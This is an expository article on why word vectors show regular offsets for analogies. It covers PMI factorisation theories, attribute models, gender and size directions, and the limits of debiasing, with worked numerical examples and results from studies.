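The same algebra explains why the starting word is usually closer to the sum than the target is. For vectors of length one, the target is closer only if the offset similarity d·e is greater than 1 − s·t, which measures how far apart the two words are. When the two offsets are equally long, they can be drawn as arrows from king, one ending at the sum and the other at queen. If the arrows meet at 60 degrees, king and the two tips form an equilateral triangle, so the sum is as far from king as from queen.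 Queen is nearer only if the angle is smaller than that. This requires a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine between real offsets is well below 0.5.

Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The sum is therefore far from the starting word, but it lies in a region with few words, and the starting word is still the nearest. This corrects an earlier suggestion by Rogers and colleagues that adding the offset typically moves the starting word too little to reach another word.

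### Countries, capitals and shuffled pairs

To find out whether regular offsets exist, one has to compare the offsets directly and decide how parallel they must be to count. Setting that threshold is difficult. For example, if all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the offset from *any* country to *any* capital points in roughly the same direction, including the offset from France to Beijing.

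Invented vectors make this concrete. Let the coordinates stand for being a capital, being French and being Chinese:

- France = (0, 1, 0) and Paris = (3, 1, 0)
- China = (0, 0, 1) and Beijing = (3, 0, 1)

The true offsets, from France to Paris and from China to Beijing, are both (3, 0, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1. If we swap the capitals, the offset from France to Beijing is (3, −1, 1) and the offset from China to Paris is (3, 1, −1). Their cosine similarity is 7/11, or about 0.64, which would look like an impressive regularity to anyone who didn't know the pairs were wrong.

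Fournier and colleagues therefore use two measures. Offset concentration is the average cosine similarity between the offsets of a relation, which is 1 for the true pairs here. Pairing consistency measures whether true pairs have more parallel offsets than wrong ones. To calculate it, they shuffle the second words of the pairs fifty times and find the probability that a randomly chosen similarity between true offsets is higher than a randomly chosen one between shuffled offsets. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every true similarity exceeds every shuffled one. If a model encoded which words were capitals but not which country each belonged to, concentration could be high while consistency stayed at 0.5.

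For Google's news vectors, the four groups of BATS relations gave these averages:

| Type of relation | Accuracy, standard rule | Accuracy, question words allowed | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 69% | 10% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | 16% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopaedic | 20% | 20% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
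| Dictionary | 6% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflection has by far the clearest regularity. Its true offsets are much more parallel than its shuffled ones, although a cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Shuffling hardly changes how parallel the offsets are for encyclopaedic relations, so most of that parallelism comes from the two classes of words lying in different parts of the vector space. Fournier and colleagues even got a higher concentration, 0.260, by pairing words from unrelated encyclopaedic categories. When they drew both words of each pair at random, the concentration fell to zero.

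The encyclopaedic group is also the only one whose accuracy didn't drop when the question words were allowed as answers. This is probably because it includes relations, such as a thing and its colour, where a question word can be the right answer.

Pairing consistency also ranks the groups and the models differently from the standard test. Encyclopaedic relations score slightly above word formation on the standard test but clearly below it on pairing consistency. Numberbatch, a set of vectors built partly from a database of general knowledge, scores 36% on inflection in the standard test, compared with 69% for word2vec, but its pairing consistency is 0.924, the highest of the six sets of vectors that Fournier and colleagues compared. The standard test can therefore understate a regularity as well as overstate it.

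The bigger problem with the usual claim about word vectors is that it is overstated. In a later paper, *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021), Fournier and Dunbar describe the parallelism as weak but above chance, with offsets closer to right angles than to parallel. Their description seems to fit the table. A model with no regular offsets would have a pairing consistency of 0.5, and word2vec exceeds this in all four groups, though only slightly in two.

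These averages don't show how regular gender is, because male and female pairs are only one of ten encyclopaedic relations, which also include capitals and animal sounds. An average of 0.559 could come from one strong relation and nine weak ones.

### Tests since 2025

Newer vectors haven't removed the problem. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, ran BATS on thirteen sets of word vectors, seven of them from large language models. They kept the exclusion rule, but they also tried a method that ranks candidates only by how parallel the offsets are, which removes the help from within-pair similarity:

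| Vectors | Standard method | Offsets only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ADA-002 | 41% | 23% |
| Google's PaLM2 Gecko | 40% | 19% |
| word2vec | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 0.2% |

Accuracy fell by half or more in most cases, as one would expect if many correct answers had depended on closeness to the starting word. But word2vec's 12% is far above chance with about 50,000 words to choose from, so its offsets do carry information. Llama 3 may still have such regularities despite its poor result, because Mahajan and colleagues gave it single words without context and used the activations of its last layer, which is trained to predict the next word rather than to compare words.

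The difficulty with Fournier and colleagues' countries and capitals also arose in a study of translation. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) examines NLLB-200, a translation model covering about 200 languages, and tests whether the offset between two concepts points the same way in every language. For fire and water, the consistency was 0.94. But across the concept pairs, consistency correlated strongly (0.84) with the distance between the two concepts, so a high value could largely reflect distance. After controlling for distance, related pairs still had more consistent offsets than unrelated ones such as stone and sleep.

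Earlier work had found that people's answers to word analogies often fit closeness to the third word better than they fit the offset, much the same shortcut that Linzen found in the test. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) collected answers from six language models to 846 of the same problems, then had 390 people rate how well a large sample of human and machine answers preserved the relation. The models' answers got slightly higher ratings on average, mainly because people produced more poor answers.

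Answers also tended to get higher ratings when their offsets were closer to parallel with the example's. This held even among the most common answers, where the language models had no advantage over people. Liu and colleagues measured the offsets in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, so the result is weak evidence about how the language models reached their answers. But it suggests that the weak regularity in word vectors partly matches relations as people understand them, at least for the relations that people chose to test.

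## Why word vectors have regular offsets

Word2vec learns only from how often words occur near each other, so any regularity in its offsets must come from those counts. Researchers have worked out much of how this happens, but they disagree about which assumptions the explanation needs.

### Counting neighbours

To count co-occurrences, a program goes through a text word by word and records every other word within a fixed distance, typically five to ten words on either side, as Lee (2015) describes in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*. The raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are. "The" often occurs near "queen", but it often occurs near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would give:

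PMI(w, x) = log [ p(w, x) / (p(w) · p(x)) ]

Here p(w, x) is the share of all recorded pairs that consist of the word w and the neighbour x, p(w) is the share with w as the word, and p(x) is the share with x as the neighbour.

Suppose a small text gives 10,000 pairs, and "queen" is the word in 200 of them. If "crown" is the neighbour in 100 of the 10,000, chance alone would put it next to "queen" 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 times. With invented counts for three neighbours, the PMI values are:

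| Neighbour | Pairs in the whole text | Expected with "queen" | Counted with "queen" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crown | 100 | 2 | 16 | 2.08 |
| the | 500 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| gearbox | 100 | 2 | 1 | −0.69 |

"Crown" occurs near "queen" eight times as often as chance predicts, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08. A PMI of zero means that two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means that they do so less often.

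PMI also equals log [ p(x | w) / p(x) ], where p(x | w) is the share of w's neighbours that are x. "Crown" makes up 8% of the neighbours of "queen" and 1% of all neighbours, so the ratio is again 8.

### What word2vec and GloVe factorise

Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that word2vec's training task, negative sampling, pushes the dot products of its vectors towards PMI values, even though word2vec never calculates PMI.

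The small text shows why. Suppose that the program makes five fake pairs for every real one, so 50,000 in all. Chance makes 50,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 10 of these "queen" and "crown", alongside the 16 real ones. The best possible guess is therefore that a "queen" and "crown" pair is real with probability 16/26, or 0.62. The logistic function gives 0.62 when the dot product is 0.47, which is the PMI of 2.08 minus log 5. In general, with k fake pairs for every real one, the best dot product is

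v_w · v′_x = PMI(w, x) − log k

where v_w is the input vector of the word and v′_x is the output vector of the neighbour.

The PMI values form a matrix, or grid, with a row for each word and a column for each neighbour. Multiplying the matrix of input vectors by the matrix of output vectors should reproduce this PMI matrix, apart from the constant log k. Writing a matrix as such a product is called factorising it.

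The factorisation can only be approximate, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words has ten billion PMI values, while two sets of 300-coordinate vectors contain 60 million numbers. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, review a result on which information the vectors preserve. A matrix of such values is a weighted sum of simple patterns, called eigenvectors, each of which gives every word one number. Vectors with 300 coordinates keep the 300 patterns with the largest weights. The result is for a matrix whose entries are close to PMI when two words occur together about as often as chance predicts, but less extreme than PMI otherwise. For "queen" and "crown", the entry would be 1.56 instead of 2.08.

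GloVe, the other widely used program of this kind, works directly from the counts. It fits the dot product of two words' vectors, plus one adjustable number for each word, to the logarithm of the pair's count. The adjustable numbers can account for how common each word is, so that the dot product is close to PMI.

The link to PMI is partly an accidental result of negative sampling, which Mikolov and colleagues adopted to save time. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, notes that with skip-gram's original formula, the dot products would have tended towards log p(x | w) instead.

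Other methods also give parallel offsets. Ri (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, applied a simple loss to co-occurrence data and got competitive analogy scores, with training up to fifty times faster. Levy and Goldberg, without any training, used rows of the PMI matrix as very long word vectors, setting negative values to zero, and could still solve many analogies by addition and subtraction. The effect therefore doesn't require a neural network, and we can look for its cause in the PMI matrix.

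### The ratio condition

The makers of GloVe conjectured that "man is to woman as king is to queen" works because, for any context word x,

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

Replacing "king" with "queen" changes how often a word x appears nearby by the same factor as replacing "man" with "woman". In Lee's examples, this factor is close to 1 for "sleep", "the" and "food", which are about as common near the male word as near the female one. It is further from 1 for "dress", "he" and "she".

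Suppose "she" makes up 1% of the neighbours of "king", 4% of those of "queen", 0.5% of those of "man" and 2% of those of "woman". The ratio of the "king" share to the "queen" share is then 1/4, as is the ratio of the "man" share to the "woman" share. If "she" makes up 1% of all neighbours, its PMI is 0 with "king", 1.39 with "queen", −0.69 with "man" and 0.69 with "woman". Subtracting the PMI for "queen" from that for "king" gives −1.39, and so does subtracting the PMI for "woman" from that for "man".

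This always happens, because taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, and the term log p(x) cancels:

PMI(king, x) − PMI(queen, x) = PMI(man, x) − PMI(woman, x)

If the condition holds exactly for every x, the four rows of the PMI matrix have equal offsets. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, prove the same for the shorter vectors of word2vec, assuming that these reproduce the matrix exactly. Replacing each PMI value with a dot product gives

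v′_x · [(king − queen) − (man − woman)] = 0

for every context word x. The vector in square brackets is at right angles to every output vector. Provided that the output vectors between them cover all directions of the space, only the zero vector satisfies this, so the two offsets are equal. The argument also works backwards, from equal offsets to equal ratios.

Real text meets the condition only roughly. Lee also lists "Elizabeth" and "Henry" among the words whose ratios differ from 1. "Elizabeth" is presumably far more common near "queen" than near "king", but only somewhat more common near "woman" than near "man". Names like these would make the offset from "king" to "queen" differ from the offset from "man" to "woman".

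The move to short vectors also introduces error. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) point out in *RAND-WALK* that the dot products of short vectors are far from the PMI values. This error seems larger than the gap between the best answer to an analogy and the runner-up, so in principle it could make the method fail. A full explanation has to show why the offsets stay regular despite the error, and why text should meet the ratio condition.

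### Random walks, paraphrases and equal distances

Arora and colleagues explain the offsets with a model of how text is generated. A topic vector c drifts slowly through a space in which every word w has a fixed vector v_w. At each step, the probability of a word w is proportional to exp(c · v_w), so words whose vectors point in a similar direction to c are likely. Neighbouring words are generated from nearly the same topic vector, which is why related words co-occur.

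Their central assumption is that the word vectors spread evenly in all directions. The total of exp(c · v_w) over all words, which turns the scores into probabilities, is then nearly the same number Z for every topic. With d coordinates, averaging over topics gives

log p(w) ≈ |v_w|² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

Subtracting the first formula for each word from the second leaves only the cross term, so PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d. This proof applies to vectors with few coordinates, whereas Levy and Goldberg's required enough coordinates to fit the whole matrix. Arora and colleagues also argue that having few dimensions helps, because much of the error averages out when many words are spread evenly across them.

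The model's weak point is its assumption that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Arora and colleagues found an even spread in their own vectors, but a 2017 study by Mimno and Thompson, cited by Ethayarajh and colleagues and by Allen, found that skip-gram vectors mostly pointed in roughly the same direction. Korchinski and colleagues add that an even spread would give all the main patterns in the PMI matrix equal weight, whereas in real text the weights vary widely. They also object that the model starts from a space of word vectors whose layout has nothing to do with relations such as gender.

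Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, make no assumption about how the vectors spread. They start from paraphrase. "King" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if the words around "king" are distributed like the words around places where "man" and "royal" both appear. In the same way, the pair "queen" and "man" can paraphrase the pair "king" and "woman". From the definition of PMI, they derive an exact equation for the rows of the matrix:

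queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error

The paraphrase error measures how differently context words are distributed around the pair "king" and "woman" and the pair "queen" and "man". The dependence error arises because the words in a pair do not occur independently. It cancels if the dependence is much the same in both pairs. The constant log k also cancels, because each side of the paraphrase has two words. When Allen and Hospedales computed the errors on a small corpus, the sum of the errors was smaller for "queen" than for the other words they compared.

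The equation is exact for the long rows, but Allen and Hospedales have to assume that shortening the vectors roughly preserves sums. They also do not prove that the errors are small, which depends on the data. In reply, Fournier and Dunbar argue in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* that the required paraphrases do not hold in real text.

Ethayarajh and colleagues look for a condition on the word pairs themselves. If four words form a parallelogram, the distance from king to queen equals the distance from man to woman. The squared distance between two vectors depends on their dot product and their lengths, and so, with a perfect fit, on PMI. The relevant quantity turns out to be the co-occurrence shifted PMI:

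csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

The higher the csPMI of two words, the closer their vectors are. According to the theorem, a set of word pairs, such as (king, queen) and (man, woman), has identical offsets exactly when three conditions hold. First, csPMI must be the same for every pair. Second, for any two pairs, the csPMI of the first words must equal the csPMI of the second words, so csPMI(king, man) must equal csPMI(queen, woman). Third, the four words must lie in one plane.

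The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The vectors must fit the matrix perfectly, every word must occur near itself at the same rate, and each word's output vector must be a scaled copy of its input vector. Mimno and Thompson also found that input and output vectors tend to point away from each other, which fits badly with the last assumption.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on vectors trained on Wikipedia. Across fourteen relations, analogies were less accurate where csPMI varied more from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70. Accuracy was 95% for well-known capitals, 84% for family relations (pairs such as brother and sister) and 9% for currencies. A country and its currency typically occurred together 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with more than 3,400 times for a country and its capital, and PMI is unreliable for rare pairs. The correlation supports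 the idea that consistent counts lead to consistent offsets, but it doesn't show that csPMI is the cause, because frequency affects both csPMI and the quality of the vectors.

### Words as lists of attributes

None of these accounts gives a reason for text to meet the ratio condition. Korchinski and colleagues derive it from an assumption about words, which they take from psychology experiments in which people describe words by listing their features. In their model, a word is a list of attributes, each with the value +1 or −1. With one attribute for being royal and another for being female, the four words are:

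- king = (+1, −1)
- man = (−1, −1)
- woman = (−1, +1)
- queen = (+1, +1)

The key assumption is that each attribute affects a word's context independently of the others. If two words agree on an attribute, their chance of co-occurring goes up by a factor 1 + s, and if they differ, it changes by a factor 1 − s. The number s depends on the attribute, and the factors for different attributes multiply. (This is the simplest version, in which both values of an attribute are equally common.)

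Because PMI is a logarithm, the product becomes a sum with one term per attribute. Each term has only two possible values, one for agreement and one for disagreement, so we can write it as δ + γab. Here a and b are the two words' values for the attribute, and their product ab is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. The strength γ is half the difference between the two logarithms, ½ log [(1 + s)/(1 − s)], and δ is their average. Adding up the attributes gives

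PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁a₁b₁ + γ₂a₂b₂ + …

The constant is the same for every pair of words, so it has no effect on offsets and we can leave it out.

Let the strength be 0.64 for royalty and 0.25 for gender. Relative to chance, two words that agree on royalty then co-occur about 3.6 times as often as two that differ. For gender the figure is about 1.65. King and queen agree on royalty and differ in gender, so their entry is 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. The full matrix is:

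| | king | man | woman | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.89 | −0.39 | −0.89 | 0.39 |
| man | −0.39 | 0.89 | 0.39 | −0.89 |
| woman | −0.89 | 0.39 | 0.89 | −0.39 |
| queen | 0.39 | −0.89 | −0.39 | 0.89 |

To factorise the matrix, we need vectors whose dot products are these entries. Multiplying each attribute by the square root of its strength, 0.8 for royalty and 0.5 for gender, gives them:

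- king = (0.8, −0.5)
- man = (−0.8, −0.5)
- woman = (−0.8, 0.5)
- queen = (0.8, 0.5)

For example, king · queen = 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, as required. The sum is now exact, since king − man + woman = (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8, −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = (0.8, 0.5), which is queen. The offsets from man to woman and from king to queen are both (0, 1). More attributes add more coordinates, but changing one attribute still changes only its own coordinate, by the same amount for every word.

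The ratio condition also holds exactly in this model. When we compare "king" with "queen", the royalty factors cancel, so the ratio depends only on the gender of the context word. It is 1.65 for a male context word and 0.61 for a female one, and comparing "man" with "woman" gives the same two numbers.

The model also explains why using logarithms helps. Without them, the matrix contains an extra pattern for the product of royalty and gender, which is +1 for queen and man and −1 for king and woman. In that coordinate, king − man + woman is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, but queen is +1. The analogy therefore gets worse once the vectors have enough coordinates to include the product.

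Too few coordinates cause a different problem. Factorisation keeps the strongest patterns first, so vectors with one coordinate would encode only royalty. The vectors for "king" and "queen" would both be 0.8, and the sum would match both words equally unless a second coordinate encoded gender.

Real languages don't have a word for every combination of attributes, and many words have no gender. Korchinski and colleagues extended the model to allow a neutral value, which would suit a word like "gearbox". They also simulated a vocabulary with twelve attributes, deleted 85% of the words at random and added noise to the counts. The analogies still worked very well. An attribute affects a large share of the matrix consistently, so its effects add up, while random errors in different entries mostly cancel.

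### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues then built word vectors directly from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and tested them on the word2vec analogy questions. Accuracy first rose as they added coordinates, as the model predicts. It was always higher with the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio than with the ratio itself, and with the logarithm it levelled off at a high number of coordinates.

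Regular offsets seem to depend little on phrases such as "king and queen", in which the two words of a pair occur side by side. Chiang and colleagues found in 2020 that analogies survive without these co-occurrences. In their most informative test, Korchinski and colleagues repeated this on their matrix. Accuracy hardly fell when they erased the entry for each pair in a relation, such as king with queen, and factorised what was left.

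The model explains this result. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the row for "king" has 10,000 entries, and erasing the entry for "queen" changes only one of them. The other entries in the rows for "king" and "queen" still differ in the way that male and female words generally do. The vector for "king" reflects that the word is male mainly because of words like "he" and "his", so the training text doesn't need to include "king" next to "queen".

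The result also shows the limits of Ethayarajh and colleagues' assumption that the vectors fit the co-occurrence table perfectly. If they did, the distance between king and queen would depend directly on how often those two words co-occur, and erasing that count would change the distance. Real vectors have too few dimensions to fit individual entries, so they mostly reflect patterns shared by many words.

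Without noise, though, the attribute model predicts perfectly parallel offsets, and the offsets Fournier and colleagues measured are far from parallel. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "bank" have several meanings and that some attributes form hierarchies. Attributes also interact in real text. For example, "Elizabeth" is common near "queen" but not especially near "woman", so royalty changes which female words appear nearby. The model therefore explains the part of the offsets that pairs share and treats the larger part, which is specific to each pair, as noise.

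### Months on a circle

Some regular relations don't produce a constant offset. Karkada and colleagues, who include all four people behind the attribute model, studied words that lie along a continuum, such as months and years. In Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur depends mainly on the interval between them. March and May, for example, co-occur about as often as September and November. The PMI matrix for the months therefore stays about the same if we move every month forward by one.

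The patterns that make up such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair of waves gives each month two coordinates that place it on a circle, with December next to January. Years don't wrap around, so they lie along an open curve. Karkada and colleagues derived these shapes mathematically and found them in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

When the months lie on a circle, "the next month" is a regular relation, but its offset changes direction from month to month. The step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August. If we use only the two strongest coordinates and ask "January is to February as July is to ?", the offset method returns June instead of August.

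Like the gender offset, the circle remains without the direct evidence. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the months still formed a circle in vectors of moderate length. They attribute this to the time of year, which also affects many other words. "Snow" and "harvest", for example, would each appear more often with some months than with others, which would help put the months in order.

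*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to more symmetries, meaning ways of rearranging words that leave their co-occurrence statistics unchanged. The circle of months is one example. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends it to how word vectors develop when a model learns to predict the next word, as the network behind the original king and queen result did.

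### Usage and meaning

In all of these accounts, an offset reflects a difference in how people use words. It matches a human attribute, such as gender, when that attribute affects which words appear nearby. A relation obvious to people, such as the one between a country and its currency, can still lack a usable offset if the two words rarely appear together in the text.

Usage can also produce an offset that doesn't follow from what a word means. If a text uses "she" more often around "nurse" than around "doctor", the vector for "nurse" will shift in the female direction, as the vector for "queen" does, even though only "queen" is female by definition. The counts alone don't show whether such a shift comes from a definition, a stereotype, or a fact about who held the job when the text was written.

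The mathematics also applies to attributes that have no name. Any property that consistently changes a word's neighbours adds a term to the PMI matrix, and the factorisation will keep that term if the effect is strong enough. The property needn't have its own coordinate, since rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. Korchinski and colleagues chose "royal" and "female" to illustrate their model and did not extract these attributes from Wikipedia. Their tests show that relations people had already listed behave as the model predicts, but not how many of the other strong patterns in the matrix correspond to anything people would recognise.

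## How gender and size are encoded as directions

Gender in words like "king" and "queen" has two values, so a model can encode it by placing male words towards one end of a direction and female words towards the other. Size is graded, with a dog between a mouse and an elephant, so a word's exact position along the size direction matters. A program can work out the relation "larger than" by comparing the positions of two words on that direction.

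To find a direction for gender or size, researchers usually start with words they choose, such as "she" and "he" or "small" and "large". If the positions of other words along that direction agree with people's judgements, the vectors contain information about the concept in a form that is easy to read out. This doesn't show that the model uses the concept as a unit, because any two lists of words define some direction, whether or not the model uses it.

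### A gender direction from ten word pairs

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for a gender direction in Google's news vectors by combining ten word pairs, including she and he, woman and man, daughter and son, and Mary and John. A single pair would have been unreliable because a word can have other uses ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb, as in "man the station") and because chance variation in the word counts affects every pair.

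They used principal component analysis to find what the ten offsets have in common. Here it picks the direction g, of length one, that gives the largest sum of squared dot products with the offsets. Suppose three offsets are (3, 1), (3, −1) and (2, 0). The squares add up to 9 + 9 + 4 = 22 along (1, 0), and to only 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 along (0, 1). The direction (1, 0) therefore accounts for 22/24, or 92%, of the total, and the rest is specific to each pair.

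In the real vectors, one direction accounted for more than half of the total, far more than any other. If the ten offsets were all equally parallel to one another, any two would have a cosine similarity above 0.44. Fournier and colleagues found an average of 0.295 for inflection, their most regular group of relations. Gender therefore seems to be one of the more regular relations in word vectors, at least for ten pairs chosen as clear examples of it.

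The gender direction g points from male to female. The dot product of a word's vector with g is the word's gender score, and a positive score means that the word lies towards the female end.

### Waitresses, sewing and nurses

To check that such pairs capture gender as people understand it, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers to list words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and words with a stereotyped gender, such as "sewing" and "football". The researchers then classified each word by whether it was closer to "she" or to "he". This gave the expected gender for 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of the stereotyped ones.

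The pair therefore works almost equally well for both lists, so the direction does not exactly match the concept "female". Both "waitress" and "sewing" lie towards "she", though only "waitress" falls under that concept. The direction better fits a looser human concept, something like "associated with women".

Occupations also vary along the direction from "he" to "she". Each occupation's score is the dot product of its word vector with that direction, so the scores don't depend on the rule about question words that distorted the doctor and nurse analogies. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist scored as the most female, and maestro, skipper and protégé as the most male. Crowd workers also rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the scores.

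The pattern appears in both Google's vectors and GloVe vectors trained on web pages, whose occupation scores had a rank correlation of 0.81. But the scores are small. Across 327 occupations, the cosine similarity with g, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component, although random pairs of directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. The order of the occupations is stronger evidence of stereotyping than the size of the scores.

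Even "male" has a slightly female score. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this may come from phrases such as "male nurse", which is several times more common than "female nurse" because writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. "Nurse" is still closer to "female" than to "male", because its vector depends on all the words that appear near it.

Another direction in the vectors helps to separate definition from stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a flat boundary can separate words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", from neutral words such as "receptionist". To find the boundary, people must again supply examples, this time of words that are gendered by definition.

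### What remains without the direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the stereotypes while keeping the link between "queen" and "female". Their method "neutralises" each word that ought to have no gender by subtracting its component along g:

w′ = w − (w · g)g

It then scales the result back to length one. All neutralised words have a gender score of exactly zero, so by this measure the bias is gone.

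Suppose, though, that the gender direction is the third of three coordinates, g = (0, 0, 1), and that the other two reflect the kind of work:

- nurse = (4, 1, 2)
- receptionist = (4, 2, 2)
- captain = (1, 4, −2)

Neutralising sets the third coordinate, the gender score, to zero. The cosine similarity of "nurse" and "captain" rises from 0.19 to 0.47, while that of "nurse" and "receptionist" stays at 0.98. The two stereotypically female jobs are still closer to each other than to the stereotypically male one.

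Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this happens in real vectors. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original scores, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. A standard program, given no information about gender, then sorted the words into two groups by how close their vectors were. The groups matched the original gender scores for 99.9% of the words before neutralising and 92.5% afterwards, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

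Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words labelled by their original gender scores and tested it on 4,000 others. Neutralising the vectors reduced its accuracy only from 98% to 89%. They repeated the tests on vectors by Zhao and colleagues, who had changed GloVe's training to put most of the gender information in one coordinate. Without that coordinate, the two groups still matched the original scores for 86% of the words, and the classifier was 97% accurate.

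Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. For example, neutralising "nurse" removes its direct link to "she", but its neighbours are still "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could therefore still learn to prefer words typical of men's CVs.

It is less clear whether all the remaining information is about gender. The most female words in the test include "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", while the most male ones include "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". A program could separate many of these by topic alone, with clothes and family on one side and sport on the other. This hardly matters for discrimination, because topics linked to gender can do the same harm. But it does matter for how the vectors encode gender. They may use several directions, or one direction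 plus many topics that happen to be more common for one gender. Either way, one can infer more about gender from the vectors than from the gender direction alone.

### Size as a position on a scale

In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) used a similar method for graded properties. To build a size direction, they subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of the vectors for "large", "big" and "huge", then averaged the nine differences. This is the same as subtracting the average vector of the small words from the average vector of the large words.

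Suppose that the vectors have two coordinates, the small words average (1, 1) and the large words average (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the size direction is (0.6, 0.8). A word's score is its dot product with this direction:

| Word | Vector | Size score |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, 2) | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 |
| dog | (2, 3) | 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6 |
| elephant | (4, 4) | 2.4 + 3.2 = 5.6 |

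The scores order the animals correctly by size and place the dog closer to the mouse than to the elephant, which agrees with common sense.

Both ends of the scale are necessary. If we used only the average of the small words, (1, 1), the dot products would be 3 for the mouse, 5 for the dog and 8 for the elephant, wrongly ranking the elephant as the smallest. "Small" and "large" share much of their meaning because both describe physical things, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared part. When Grand and colleagues used only one end, the median correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.06.

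The study included 52 tests, each pairing one of nine categories with one of 17 properties, such as animals with size or sports with danger. The word vectors came from GloVe, which was trained on about 42 billion words of web text. For each test, 25 people rated every item on a slider whose ends were labeled with the words that defined the direction.

The correlation with the average rating was above 0.5 in 25 of the 52 tests. These are some of the results for gender, size and weight, where the last column gives the share of pairs that the scores put in the same order as people did:

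| Test | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| First names by gender | 0.94 | 87% |
| Professions by gender | 0.92 | 84% |
| Animals by gender | 0.70 | 73% |
| Mythological creatures by size | 0.70 | 76% |
| Animals by size | 0.67 | 74% |
| US states by size | 0.35 | 58% |
| World cities by size | 0.14 | 56% |
| Animals by weight | 0.07 | 51% |

The gender direction matched human ratings well in all six categories that Grand and colleagues tested. But their choice of names and professions made high correlations easier to get, because both sets had a wide spread of clear cases. The names included the 20 most common male and 20 most common female names, and the researchers tried to balance the professions between stereotypically male and female jobs.

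Positions along the size direction correlated with people's ratings for animals and mythological creatures, but the correlations for states and cities were not statistically significant. Grand and colleagues also planned to test clothing by size, but dropped the test because the raters hardly agreed. Disagreement among raters doesn't explain most of the other failures, because ratings in the typical test were very consistent and the correlations were only modestly higher where people agreed more.

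The failure for weight is the most puzzling, because heavy animals are mostly large. The size direction would presumably have predicted the weight ratings far better than the weight direction did. So the vectors probably contain information about which animals are heavy, but the direction defined by the chosen words didn't capture it, possibly because words such as "heavy" and "light" have many uses unrelated to weight, as in "heavy rain" and "light blue". The same could happen with any concept, so a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

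Success also depends on which vectors the researchers use. The median correlation across the tests was 0.47 for GloVe, 0.42 for BERT (an early language model) and 0.33 for word2vec.

To check whether a few extreme items, such as whales and mice, had produced the good results, Grand and colleagues removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 tests that had succeeded on both measures. The median correlation in these tests fell from 0.61 but was still 0.47, so the directions also carry information about ordinary cases. People's ratings also became less consistent, which may account for part of the fall.

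The nine differences behind each direction were only roughly parallel. On average, each difference had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight. This is much higher than the 0.10 between differences for unrelated properties, but partly because differences such as "large minus small" and "large minus tiny" share a word.

### From size to "larger than"

Subtracting two scores gives relative size. The elephant scores 5.6 − 2.2 = 3.4 more than the mouse and 5.6 − 3.6 = 2.0 more than the dog, so it is larger than both. We get the same numbers by subtracting the vectors before taking the dot product. Elephant − mouse is (3, 2), and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is also 3.4.

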